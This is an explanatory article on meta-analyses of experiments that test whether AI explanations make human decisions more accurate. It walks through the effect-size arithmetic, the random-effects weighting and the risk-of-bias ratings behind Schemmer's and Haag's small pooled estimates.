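# Do AI explanations make human decisions more accurate? Pooled evidence from user studies

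## What do these experiments compare, and how are their results pooled?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Many of the systems that flag abusive comments, sort medical images or predict whether a defendant will reoffend are statistical models so complex that even their developers cannot tell from the model itself why it made a given prediction. An explanation accompanies the prediction and might highlight the decisive region of a photograph or list the factors that counted most. Organisations want explanations for several reasons, including debugging and accountability. A more practical reason is to improve decisions, and many experiments have tested whether people who receive AI advice but make the final decision themselves are more accurate when the advice comes with an explanation.

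Explanations could plausibly make human decisions more accurate by helping people judge when to follow an AI's advice. A person who sees only the AI's answer has little basis for that judgment. An explanation that makes no sense for the case at hand suggests that the advice may be wrong, while one that fits the case is a reason to accept it. But explanations could also plausibly distract people from the case itself or make wrong answers more convincing. Individual experiments, many of them small, have found both benefits and harms. Several researchers have therefore used meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into a weighted average.

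### A typical experiment

Researchers usually recruit participants on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant answers a series of questions to which the researchers know the correct answer, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a hotel review is fake, or what breed a dog is. The researchers randomly assign participants to work without help, to see the AI's prediction for each question, or to see the prediction with an explanation. All participants make the final decision themselves, and those who see the AI's prediction can ignore it. The researchers then record the share of correct answers.

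*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used this design with photographs of food. Participants each answered 24 questions about whether fat made up more than a stated percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The researchers scripted a simulated AI to be right 75% of the time. People with no AI scored 46%, people who saw only its predictions scored 68%, and people who also saw explanations scored 74%.

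Four levels of accuracy matter in such an experiment: that of a person who gets no AI advice (the *unaided person*), a person who sees the AI's prediction without an explanation (*unexplained advice*), a person who sees the prediction with an explanation (*explained advice*), and the AI by itself (the *AI acting alone*).

Researchers make three comparisons among these levels, each to answer a different question. In a made-up example, unaided people classify 65% of cases correctly, people with unexplained advice 76%, people with explained advice 74%, and the AI alone 80%.

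| Contrast | What it compares | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation effect | Explained advice minus unexplained advice | 74 − 76 = −2 points |
| Augmentation | Person with AI advice minus unaided person | 74 − 65 = +9 points |
| Synergy | Person with AI advice minus the better of unaided person and AI acting alone | 74 − 80 = −6 points |

In this example, the AI helped people considerably, the explanations slightly reduced accuracy, and the AI would have done better alone. If the AI alone had scored 70% and the people had scored the same as before, synergy would have been +4 points, augmentation would still have been positive, and the explanation effect would still have been negative. The only impossible combination of signs is positive synergy without positive augmentation, because the better of the two baselines cannot be lower than the unaided person's score.

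Which contrast matters depends on the use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, argue that most people who speak of the potential of human–AI systems mean synergy, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two is better. Augmentation is the relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation and a person must decide. Neither contrast isolates the effect of the explanation. In the food-image study, the group given advice with explanations scored 28 points higher than the unaided group, but the group given advice without explanations scored 22 points higher. The unaided group also scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question, so almost any competent adviser would have produced a large augmentation. A claim that "XAI improves decisions" can rest entirely on a comparison with unaided people,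 in which case it credits the explanation with gains that came from the prediction.

Some experiments with explanations measure none of the three contrasts. In what Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task, participants guess what the AI will answer, so they have to study the explanation in a way that someone busy with a real decision may not. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, excluded such experiments from his meta-analysis, along with those in which participants saw no explanation while doing the task. He also kept only between-subjects comparisons, in which different people receive different kinds of help. When the same people work first with unexplained advice and then with explained advice, any gain may reflect their practice at the task. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable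 Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the first meta-analysis of the question, had also kept only between-subjects comparisons.

### What counts as an explanation

The explanations take several forms, which can be illustrated with an AI that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

*Feature attribution* shows how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, for instance with bars beside a person's age, education and working hours. For text, the display usually colours the influential words, and for images it highlights the influential regions.

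*Example-based explanations* show the user similar cases, such as four other people whom the AI treats as comparable and whose predicted income falls in the same bracket.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. For example, the explanation might be that the AI would have placed this person above the threshold if they had two more years of schooling.

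*Rule-based explanations* state the conditions under which the AI gives its answer. In one type, called an anchor, the prediction stays the same as long as those conditions hold, however the other features change.

A *confidence score* shows how sure the AI is of its prediction, for instance 85%. It includes no reason for the prediction, but it gives the user some indication of when to be careful.

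Researchers classify these forms differently. Haag analyzes only attributions, examples and counterfactuals, and he counts anchors as counterfactuals because both describe how the prediction responds to changes in the input. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation so that unexplained advice means a bare prediction in every study. As a result, some of the explanation effects in their average come from participants whose only explanation was a percentage.

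### From two group means to one effect size

Experiments differ in the difficulty of the task and in how widely participants' scores scatter. To put them on a common scale, meta-analysts usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread of scores within the groups. The result is the *standardized mean difference*, or SMD:

SMD = (mean with explained advice − mean with unexplained advice) ÷ pooled standard deviation

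The standard deviation (SD) measures how far participants typically are from their group's average, and the pooled SD combines the SDs of the two groups. An SMD of 0.5 means the group averages are half a pooled SD apart.

The food-image study can show the calculation in full. The table in Schemmer and colleagues gives 65 people with explained advice, a mean of 74% and an SD of 12.09 points. For unexplained advice it gives 19 people, a mean of 68% and an SD of 10.90. Pooling begins with the squares of the SDs, each of which counts in proportion to its group's size less one:

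(64 × 12.09² + 18 × 10.90²) ÷ 82 ≈ 140.2

The square root of 140.2 is 11.84, so the SMD is 6 ÷ 11.84 = 0.507. This ratio is slightly too large on average in small samples. *Hedges' g* corrects it by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4 × 82 − 1) = 0.991, where 82 is the number of participants minus two, which gives g = 0.50. The correction lowers the estimate by only about 1% here, but it would lower it by about 5% in a comparison of two groups of nine people, and the same table contains two comparisons of that size.

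An estimate from 84 people is uncertain, and the next step is to say by how much. The sampling variance of g, written v, is approximately

v = (65 + 19) ÷ (65 × 19) + g² ÷ (2 × 84) = 0.0680 + 0.0015 = 0.0695

Almost all of v comes from the group sizes, and the smaller group contributes most. If the group given explanations had a thousand people and the other had 19, v would still be above 0.05. The standard error is the square root of v, 0.264. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.01 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

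Buçinca and colleagues reported the same six-point difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02). The discrepancy probably arises because the two analyses count different things. Their test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, which matches counting each of 24 answers from 84 people as a separate observation (84 × 24 − 2). The SMD counts people instead. If some participants are consistently better than others, 24 answers from one person carry less information than 24 answers from 24 people, and the interval based on people is safer to rely on.

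The standard deviation (SD) is the weakest input in this calculation. Many experimenters publish a chart with error bars but no table of SDs, so the meta-analyst has to estimate them from the bars. The error bars in the food-image study show one standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group size. The SDs in the table match bars of 1.5 points for the explained group (1.5 × √65 = 12.09) and 2.5 points for the unexplained group (2.5 × √19 = 10.90). If the bar for the explained group were 2 points long, its SD would be 16.1 and g would fall from 0.50 to 0.39, even though the accuracies would be the same. Schemmer and colleagues guarded against misreadings by having two researchers extract such values separately and then discuss the differences. Meta-analysts exclude a study if nobody can recover an SD. Haag excluded eight reports for this reason after their authors did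 not answer his requests.

Many experiments also test several explanations against a single group that gets advice without an explanation. One experiment on toxic online comments had three versions of highlighted text and one comparison group. Using the whole comparison group for each version would count the same people three times and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Schemmer and colleagues divide the group among the versions, so each of the three effects is based on 80 people with explained advice and 27 without. Haag does the same. Vaccaro and colleagues keep comparison groups whole and use a *three-level model*, which treats effects from the same experiment as related. The food-image study needed no adjustment because the table includes only one comparison from it, which covers all 19 people.

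### Weighting the studies

Meta-analysts weight each effect by its precision, usually the inverse of its variance (1/v), because a plain average would count a comparison of 18 people as much as one of 312. They then divide the sum of the weighted effects by the sum of the weights to get the pooled effect.

Weighting experiments by 1/v alone gives a *fixed-effect* analysis, which is usually interpreted as assuming that every experiment estimates the same true effect. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011) explain in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* that, under this assumption, all the results would coincide if every study had an infinitely large sample. This is hard to believe for AI explanations, which can be as different as a heatmap on a photograph and a rule about a defendant's criminal record. The people, tasks and AI systems also differ. A *random-effects* model allows the true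 effect to vary between experiments and estimates the mean of those true effects. The meta-analyses by Schemmer, Haag and Vaccaro all use random-effects models.

The variance of the true effects carries the symbol τ² (tau squared). In training material from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, the random-effects weight of a study is

weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

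Because τ² is the same for every study, it evens the weights out. Schemmer and colleagues estimated τ² = 0.0737 for their comparisons of explained with unexplained advice. Their largest comparison comes from an experiment in which 312 people identified dog breeds, and its sampling variance is about 0.0128. Set beside the food-image study with its 84 people, this gives:

| | Food images (84 people) | Dog breeds (312 people) | Ratio |
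|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance v | 0.0695 | 0.0128 | |
| Fixed-effect weight, 1/v | 14.4 | 78 | 5.4 |
| Random-effects weight, 1/(v + 0.0737) | 6.98 | 11.6 | 1.65 |

The published shares of the total weight, 9.5% and 15.7%, have the same ratio. Adding more participants would change little. An experiment with a million people would have a sampling variance close to zero and a weight of 1/0.0737, or 13.6, which is still less than twice the weight of the food-image study.

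This levelling makes sense because, when true effects differ, several modest experiments in different settings tell us more about the average effect than one enormous experiment, which measures the effect precisely in only one setting. But it also gives small studies more influence on the result, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. If small experiments tend to be published only when they find a benefit, a random-effects average will reflect more of that bias than a fixed-effect average would. Levelling the weights also doesn't correct for studies that fit the question poorly. The dog-breed comparison has the most weight in its pool, although the "explanation" it tested was a confidence score.

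### The average effect and the spread around it

A random-effects analysis estimates both the mean effect and how much the true effects vary, but readers often treat the mean as the whole result. Riley and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented meta-analyses of a blood-pressure drug. Both give a mean effect of −0.33 (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.18), where negative values mean lower blood pressure. In one, the ten studies agree closely, and −0.33 is a fair description of the drug's effect everywhere. In the other, the results vary widely, and −0.33 is the average of effects that truly differ. The *confidence interval* is the same in both because it shows only how precisely the mean is estimated. With enough studies, it can become very narrow even when the true effects are far apart. Even specialists often misread these results. When Riley and colleagues examined 44 medical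 reviews with random-effects analyses, they found none that correctly interpreted the result as an average effect.

The width of the confidence interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. Schemmer and colleagues used the normal distribution, as in the calculation for the food-image study above. Deeks and colleagues caution that this can make the interval too narrow when there are few studies, because it ignores the uncertainty in τ². Haag, like Vaccaro and colleagues, used the Knapp–Hartung adjustment, which accounts for that uncertainty and generally widens the interval.

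*Heterogeneity* is the name for real differences between the effects of different studies, as opposed to differences that arise by chance from having sampled these participants and not others. The statistic that authors report most often for it is I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain. One way to write it is

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + typical sampling variance)

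In the second blood-pressure example, I² is 71%, meaning that an estimated 71% of the variation is due to real differences and the rest to chance. In Schemmer and colleagues, I² is 57% for the comparisons of advice with and without explanations.

Because I² is a proportion, it does not measure how far apart the effects are. A Cochrane conference abstract calls its use for this purpose ubiquitous and incorrect. With τ² = 0.0737 and I² = 57%, the typical sampling variance is about 0.056. If every experiment had recruited four times as many people, that variance would have fallen to about 0.014 and I² would have risen to 84%, even though the true effects varied just as much as before. I² can therefore be high in a set of large experiments whose effects hardly differ in practical terms, and low in a set of small experiments whose effects differ in important ways.

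The *prediction interval* answers the question that I² leaves open. It gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. The square root of τ² is the standard deviation of the true effects, here 0.27, and roughly 95% of them should lie within 1.96 × 0.27 = 0.53 of the mean. This simple range ignores the fact that both the mean and τ² are estimates. The formula that Deeks and colleagues give makes allowance for it:

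prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96 that shrinks as the number of studies grows. In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained with unexplained advice, which covers eleven effects, the standard error is about 0.12. The confidence interval extends 0.23 on each side of the mean, and the prediction interval extends 0.67. More experiments would steadily narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because most of the prediction interval's width comes from τ², which reflects real variation that more data would not remove.

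For anyone about to add explanations to a particular system, the prediction interval is more useful than the mean. If the mean is slightly above zero but the prediction interval reaches well below it, explanations help on average across the settings studied but probably do harm in some settings. The interval rests on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve, and Deeks and colleagues warn that it can be much too wide or much too narrow when there are few studies. It also reflects differences in study quality, so if poor design leads some experiments to overstate the benefit, the interval widens even when explanations work equally well everywhere.

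### Why an SMD is not a gain in percentage points

The meta-analyses report standardized mean differences (SMDs). An SMD of 0.10 does not correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy, because the conversion depends on the standard deviation, which in these experiments depends partly on how many cases each participant sees.

The following is a calculation from the binomial formula and uses no experimental data. Imagine participants who are all equally able and who each have a 70% chance of getting any given case right. Their scores will still differ by luck, as the number of heads differs between people who toss the same coin. With 10 cases each, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or about 14.5 percentage points. With 50 cases each it is about 6.5 points, since luck evens out over a longer series. Now let an explanation raise accuracy by 2 points in both experiments:

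| Cases per participant | SD from chance alone | Gain in accuracy | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 2 points | 0.14 |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 2 points | 0.31 |

The benefit to the decision-maker is the same, but the SMD more than doubles. Real participants also differ in skill, which adds spread that longer testing does not remove. If skill varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, the two SMDs would be 0.12 and 0.19, so the distortion would be smaller but still present. In the food-image study, the spread seems to come from both luck and skill. Over 24 questions at 74% accuracy, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 9 points, and the one in the table is 12.

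In the same table, a smaller gain can have a larger SMD. In an experiment on insulin doses for diabetes, people given rule-based explanations scored 5 points higher than people given unexplained advice, an SMD of 0.59. The food-image study had a larger gain of 6 points but an SMD of only 0.50. Example-based explanations in the insulin experiment raised scores by 8 points, an SMD of 1.36. The insulin experiment's SMDs are larger relative to its gains because its participants' scores varied less, and an SMD divides the gain by the spread of scores.

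Deeks and colleagues say that standardizing is appropriate only when differences in standard deviation between studies reflect differences in the measuring scale, not in the reliability of the measurement or in how much the participants really vary. Experiments on AI advice do not meet this condition well. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies in their sample measured accuracy on as few as 15 distinct images and others on as many as 500. They add that their weights, like those of most meta-analyses, account for the number of participants but not the number of images.

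Vaccaro and colleagues had little choice but to use SMDs, because they combined accuracy with other measures, such as error and ratings of quality, that share no common unit. Haag, like Schemmer and colleagues, included only studies that scored people by the share of correct decisions. Both could have averaged the differences directly in percentage points, the method that Deeks and colleagues describe for outcomes on a single scale. Equal gains in percentage points aren't always equally hard to achieve, since moving from 96% to 98% is usually harder than moving from 60% to 62%. But readers wouldn't have needed to convert the results from SMDs, which can only be done roughly. In the eleven comparisons of explained with unexplained advice in Schemmer and colleagues' table, the standard deviations run from about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.10 corresponds to an accuracy gain of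 about 0.5 to 1.2 points.

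## How much do explanations add to AI advice on average?

Two meta-analyses have pooled experiments that compare AI advice with and without explanations, and both found that explanations have an average effect close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated a standardized mean difference of 0.07, and Haag (2026) estimated 0.09. Either figure corresponds to a difference in accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Although the estimates are almost the same, Schemmer and colleagues concluded that they had found no effect, while Haag concluded that explanations help slightly.

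### The first pool: eleven comparisons

In February 2022, Schemmer and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 393 articles on explainable AI and user experiments. They looked for articles with at least one user study that reported how well people did the same task with and without AI help. After applying these criteria and following citations in both directions, they had 33 articles. They kept nine of these, excluding articles that did not involve classification (choosing among fixed answers), did not report mean accuracy, gave the same participants several kinds of help, or left out information such as sample sizes.

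Only six of the nine articles could be used to estimate the effect of explanations, because the other three had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The six articles cover seven experiments, some of which tested more than one explanation, for eleven comparisons in total. The comparisons involve 999 people, 605 who received advice with an explanation and 394 who received advice without one.

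A *forest plot* is the usual display for such data. It has a line for each comparison, showing its effect and confidence interval, and a last line for the average. The table below lists the same information, from the most negative effect to the most positive. Some control groups look small because the team split each shared control group among the comparisons that used it.

| Task and explanation | People (explained / unexplained) | Accuracy, % (explained / unexplained) | SMD (95% CI) |
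|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, rules | 50 / 50 | 60.0 / 63.9 | −0.55 (−0.95 to −0.15) |
| Income, feature attribution | 9 / 9 | 65.5 / 70.0 | −0.49 (−1.43 to 0.45) |
| Toxic comments, keywords highlighted | 80 / 27 | 51.8 / 52.5 | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.35) |
| Income, confidence score | 9 / 9 | 69.8 / 70.0 | −0.03 (−0.96 to 0.89) |
| Toxic comments, full highlighting | 80 / 27 | 52.4 / 52.5 | −0.02 (−0.45 to 0.42) |
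| Toxic comments, partial highlighting | 80 / 27 | 52.6 / 52.5 | 0.01 (−0.42 to 0.45) |
| Dog breeds, confidence score | 152 / 160 | 80.1 / 79.9 | 0.02 (−0.20 to 0.24) |
| Income, rules | 50 / 50 | 73.0 / 70.0 | 0.28 (−0.11 to 0.68) |
| Fat in food, examples and rules | 65 / 19 | 74.0 / 68.0 | 0.50 (−0.01 to 1.02) |
| Insulin dose, rules | 15 / 8 | 70.0 / 65.0 | 0.59 (−0.29 to 1.46) |
| Insulin dose, examples | 15 / 8 | 73.0 / 65.0 | 1.36 (0.40 to 2.32) |

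Five of the eleven effects lie between −0.09 and 0.02, which means the explanation changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The other six are much larger, some positive and some negative. The most negative effect comes from an experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They scored 3.9 points lower when the AI's prediction came with a rule that explained it. The same researchers tested the same type of rule on income predictions, with groups of the same size, and people who saw the rule scored 3 points higher. The largest positive effect, a gain of 8 points, comes from the insulin experiment with examples, which compared only 15 people with 8.

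The insulin comparison with examples has 4.3% of the weight, so it adds 0.043 × 1.36, or 0.058, to the average. The reoffending comparison has 11.8% and subtracts 0.065, so the two extremes nearly cancel out. Over the whole table, the weighted positive effects add up to 0.17 and the negative ones to −0.10, which gives the published average of 0.07.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30. The p-value is 0.53, so if explanations made no difference on average, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about half the time. The prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a similar new experiment could show a substantial benefit or a substantial harm, as Schemmer and colleagues also concluded.

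Individual rows of the table deserve little confidence. Two intervals exclude zero, those for reoffending and for insulin with examples, but the researchers who ran those experiments reported no significant difference between explained and unexplained advice. In the food experiment, the researchers reported a significant benefit, but the interval just includes zero. Such discrepancies are unsurprising when groups are this small.

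### Haag's larger pool

The second estimate has appeared in two versions. Haag (2024) presented the first, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, at a workshop in December 2024. He searched three databases in January 2023 and found 420 papers after removing duplicates. Fourteen papers with 16 studies met his criteria. The average explanation effect was 0.09 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.18, p = 0.074), which he described as no detectable effect.

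For the journal article, Haag reused the same search terms in the three databases, which now returned 1,015 records, or 786 without duplicates. He and a research assistant screened them independently, then followed citations backward and forward from the relevant ones. The final set has 27 articles with 33 studies, about twice as many as before. Only 10 of the articles came from the database search, and the other 17 from following citations. Researchers evidently describe these experiments in very different words, so some eligible ones are probably still missing.

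Little of this research can answer the question. Haag found 235 reports that tested one of his three explanation types on people and measured how well they performed, but only about one in nine was usable. Of the reports he excluded, 82 had no control group, meaning no participants who worked either without help or with unexplained advice. Another 47 had an unsuitable design, such as giving the same people several kinds of help in turn, and 37 had no objective measure of right and wrong decisions.

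Haag drew 68 estimates of the explanation effect from those reports, involving about 7,706 participants. The average is again 0.09. Its confidence interval now runs from 0.01 to 0.16, the p-value is 0.02, and I² is 50%. He concluded that explanations improve accuracy over unexplained advice, but only modestly.

The pool grew partly because Haag defines unexplained advice more broadly. Schemmer's team treated a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag accepts a prediction with a confidence score as unexplained advice. This difference affects two experiments in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score, and others saw the words that had influenced the prediction. Under Schemmer's definition, both groups received explained advice, so the experiments contribute nothing to the explanation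 effect. Under Haag's definition, they contribute several comparisons. According to the means Schemmer's team lists, people who saw the highlighted words scored 1 to 1.5 points lower than the confidence-score group on beer reviews, and 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on book reviews.

Haag includes control groups that saw the AI's confidence scores. If those scores help people decide, explanations have less room to show a benefit, because these control groups already have some of that help. In the dog-breed and income experiments, adding a confidence score changed accuracy by only 0.2 points each, which gives no sign that the scores help. Haag acknowledges that mixing control groups with and without confidence scores could add to the differences between results.

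His published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the true effects vary. If all 68 estimates had equal weight, the variance of a single estimate would be about 68 times the squared standard error of the average, or 68 × 0.038² ≈ 0.098. With an I² of 50%, half of that variance reflects real differences. The standard deviation of the true effects is then about 0.22, and the prediction interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.5. This is narrower than the 2022 interval but still includes both harm and benefit. A few unusual comparisons account for much of the spread.

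### The same estimate with two conclusions

| | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Haag, workshop version, 2024 | Haag, journal article, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles included | 9 | 14 | 27 |
| Explanation effect (95% CI) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| p-value | 0.53 | 0.074 | 0.02 |
| Explained advice against unaided people (95% CI) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

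The estimated effect of explanations was the same in both of Haag's versions. Extra studies made the estimate more precise, which raised the lower end of the interval from just below zero to just above it and changed the conclusion from no detectable effect to a small positive one. The evidence changed much less than the conclusions suggest, since p-values of 0.074 and 0.02 differ very little when the estimate is the same. The later p-value also rises above the usual threshold of 0.05 if the studies with a high risk of bias are left out.

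The 2022 estimate is compatible with both versions. Its interval, from −0.15 to 0.30, contains Haag's whole interval, from 0.01 to 0.16. Schemmer's team had too little data to reliably detect an effect of this size. With a standard error of about 0.12, their analysis would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in eight if explanations truly raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. Haag also attributes the earlier non-significant result to the small number of articles.

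A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09. The largest comparison in the 2022 table had 312 people in total. Many separate experiments would therefore find no significant difference whether the average effect is zero or 0.09, so counting how many found one cannot show which is true.

"No effect found" is a fair summary of the 2022 data, but those data don't show that explanations do nothing. An average SMD as high as 0.30 was still possible, which would be a gain of 3.6 points at the larger standard deviations in these experiments. Haag's larger pool mainly lowers that upper limit. If his interval is right, the average is at most about 0.16, which is below the 0.2 that a common rule of thumb counts as small. Whether the average is slightly above zero or exactly zero is much less certain, but it also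 matters less to anyone deciding whether to build explanations into a system.

The two meta-analyses share some of their experiments. Haag also took standard deviations from the earlier analysis where the original articles did not give them, so any errors in those numbers would carry over. Their similar estimates, 0.07 and 0.09, are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the analyses had no experiments in common.

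### What 0.09 means in correct decisions

The standard deviations in the 2022 comparisons ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.45 to 1.1 points. If people with unexplained advice get 700 of 1,000 decisions right, people with explained advice would get about 705 to 711 right. Converted the same way, Haag's interval runs from 0.05 points to just under 2 points.

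This conversion assumes that standard deviations in Haag's pool are like those in the earlier one. The pools share some experiments, but Haag's is much larger, and the standard deviations in the added experiments may differ. If the standard deviation were typically 15 points, 0.09 would correspond to about 1.4 points, and no plausible value would make the average gain large.

Another way to picture the effect is to compare the scores of two people, one drawn at random from each group. With an SMD of zero, the person with explained advice would do better half the time. With an SMD of 0.09 and scores that follow a bell curve, that person would do better about 52.5% of the time. The groups' scores overlap almost completely, so someone who saw only a few scores from each group could not reliably tell which group had the explanations.

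Whether a gain of one percentage point in accuracy is worthwhile depends on the decision and on how much time and attention the explanation takes. Haag points out that accuracy doesn't measure decision time, mental effort or what people learn over longer periods. A bank that makes a million lending decisions a year would get 5,000 to 11,000 more of them right if the average applied to its system. But the true effects vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect at any particular bank.

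### Why "explainable AI improves performance" can still be true

Both meta-analyses also compare explained advice with no advice at all, and find far larger effects. The average effect is 0.59 in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis (33 comparisons, 5,083 participants) and 0.52 in Haag's (38 comparisons, about 4,589 participants). With standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of 2.6 to 6.2 points, almost six times the gain from adding explanations to AI advice.

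These results are easy to misread because "XAI assistance" in both studies means the AI's prediction together with an explanation. When Schemmer and colleagues report "a statistically positive impact of XAI on users' performance" in their abstract, they are comparing people who had both with people who had neither. They warn later in the paper that this should be read as a positive effect of some form of AI advice, but people citing the result can easily leave that out. Haag, in his introduction, describes the 2022 meta-analysis as "reporting an overall positive effect" without saying which comparison he means, although he distinguishes the comparisons in his discussion.

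It is tempting to subtract 0.07 from 0.59 and credit the remaining 0.52 to the AI's predictions. The two averages come from mostly different experiments, however. Of the 33 comparisons with unaided people, 26 come from the three articles that had no group with a bare prediction. A safer method is to look at experiments that had all three groups. The tables in Schemmer and colleagues contain five:

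| Task | Unaided, % correct | Unexplained advice, % correct | Explained advice, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 |
| Toxic comments (average of three versions) | 54.4 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| Income | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Dog breeds | 68.1 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Fat in food | 46.5 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Simple average | 59.3 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

On average across the five, seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and adding an explanation raised it by 1 more point.

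This is a simple average of five experiments, and it is strongly affected by the food-image experiment, where unaided people did worse than chance. Without that experiment, the prediction adds 4 points and the explanation subtracts about 0.2. Results also vary more between experiments than the averages suggest. In the dog-breed experiment, people gained almost 12 points from the prediction and almost nothing from the confidence score. In the reoffending experiment, the prediction itself made no real difference, so there was no gain for an explanation to increase. For toxic comments, people did slightly worse with advice than without it, and no version of the highlighting changed that.

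The beer reviews are a particularly clear example of a gain wrongly credited to explanations. Unaided people judged 82% of them correctly, while people who saw the AI's prediction with only a confidence score judged 89% correctly. Under the 2022 definition, this 7-point gain counts toward the average for explained advice, although nobody in the group saw any reason for the AI's answer. Its effect size, 1.19, is one of the larger ones in that pool.

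The 0.52 figure is still the relevant kind of estimate for an organisation that has no AI support and is considering a system with built-in explanations. An organisation that already shows people AI predictions needs an estimate of the effect of adding explanations.

### Medical experiments outside the two pools

A limited search found no other meta-analyses from 2025 or 2026, in medicine or elsewhere, that pool the explanation effect. Newer pooled work on AI and human decisions covers related questions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration that updates itself as studies appear, estimates augmentation and synergy. Its secondary outcomes compare AI acting alone with people who have AI support and with people who don't. None of these comparisons isolates what an explanation adds to a prediction.

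Medical researchers have run experiments that isolate what explanations add to AI advice, but often with the same doctors in every condition, a design that both Schemmer's team and Haag exclude. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of explanations for clinicians, includes one such experiment. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a prediction and an image that highlighted the regions behind it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlighting. The 0.8-point gain from adding the highlighting was not statistically significant. It is about the size the pooled estimate would suggest, and practice may account for some of it because the conditions came one after another.

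*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a larger gain. In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with only the AI's prediction in one phase and with a prediction and an explanation in another. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas they recognised and the share of other lesions they correctly ruled out, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 percentage points.

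The study reports this gain as an effect size of 0.29, which is not on the same scale as the pooled 0.09. The study divides the average gain by the spread of the doctors' individual changes, whereas the meta-analyses divide by the spread of scores between people. The published confidence intervals imply that the doctors' scores had a standard deviation of around 11 or 12 points, so the effect would be about 0.24 on the meta-analyses' scale. That is well above the pooled average and well within the apparent range of true effects. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

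## How far can the small average effect be trusted?

The average explanation effect of 0.09 changes little when Haag leaves out questionable or extreme results. Whether the average is above zero is less certain, because that depends on four experiments with a high risk of bias and on how the analysis treats multiple results from the same experiment.

| Estimates included | SMD (95% CI) | I² |
|---|---|---|
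| All 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| All but one, each left out in turn | from 0.08 to 0.10 | – |
| All but the five most extreme | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 15% |
| All but those at high risk of bias | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 53% |
| Only those at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | – |

### Experiments at risk of bias

Haag rated the risk of bias in each of his 33 experiments with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. The rater answers set questions about five possible sources of bias: how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether the groups received the help intended for them, whether outcome data are missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating. Seventeen experiments were rated low risk, twelve some concerns and four high risk.

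Most of the problems were in how participants were assigned to groups. Many articles do not explain the method or show that the groups were alike at the start. Some researchers also excluded eligible people after assigning them, which can make explanations appear to help when they don't. For example, if researchers drop everyone who fails a question about the explanation, they remove inattentive people only from the group that saw explanations.

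The effect of explanations differs by rating. The last column below gives the p-value that each confidence interval implies.

| Risk of bias | SMD (95% CI) | Published p-value | Implied p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.38 | about 0.3 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | 0.02 | about 0.14 |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

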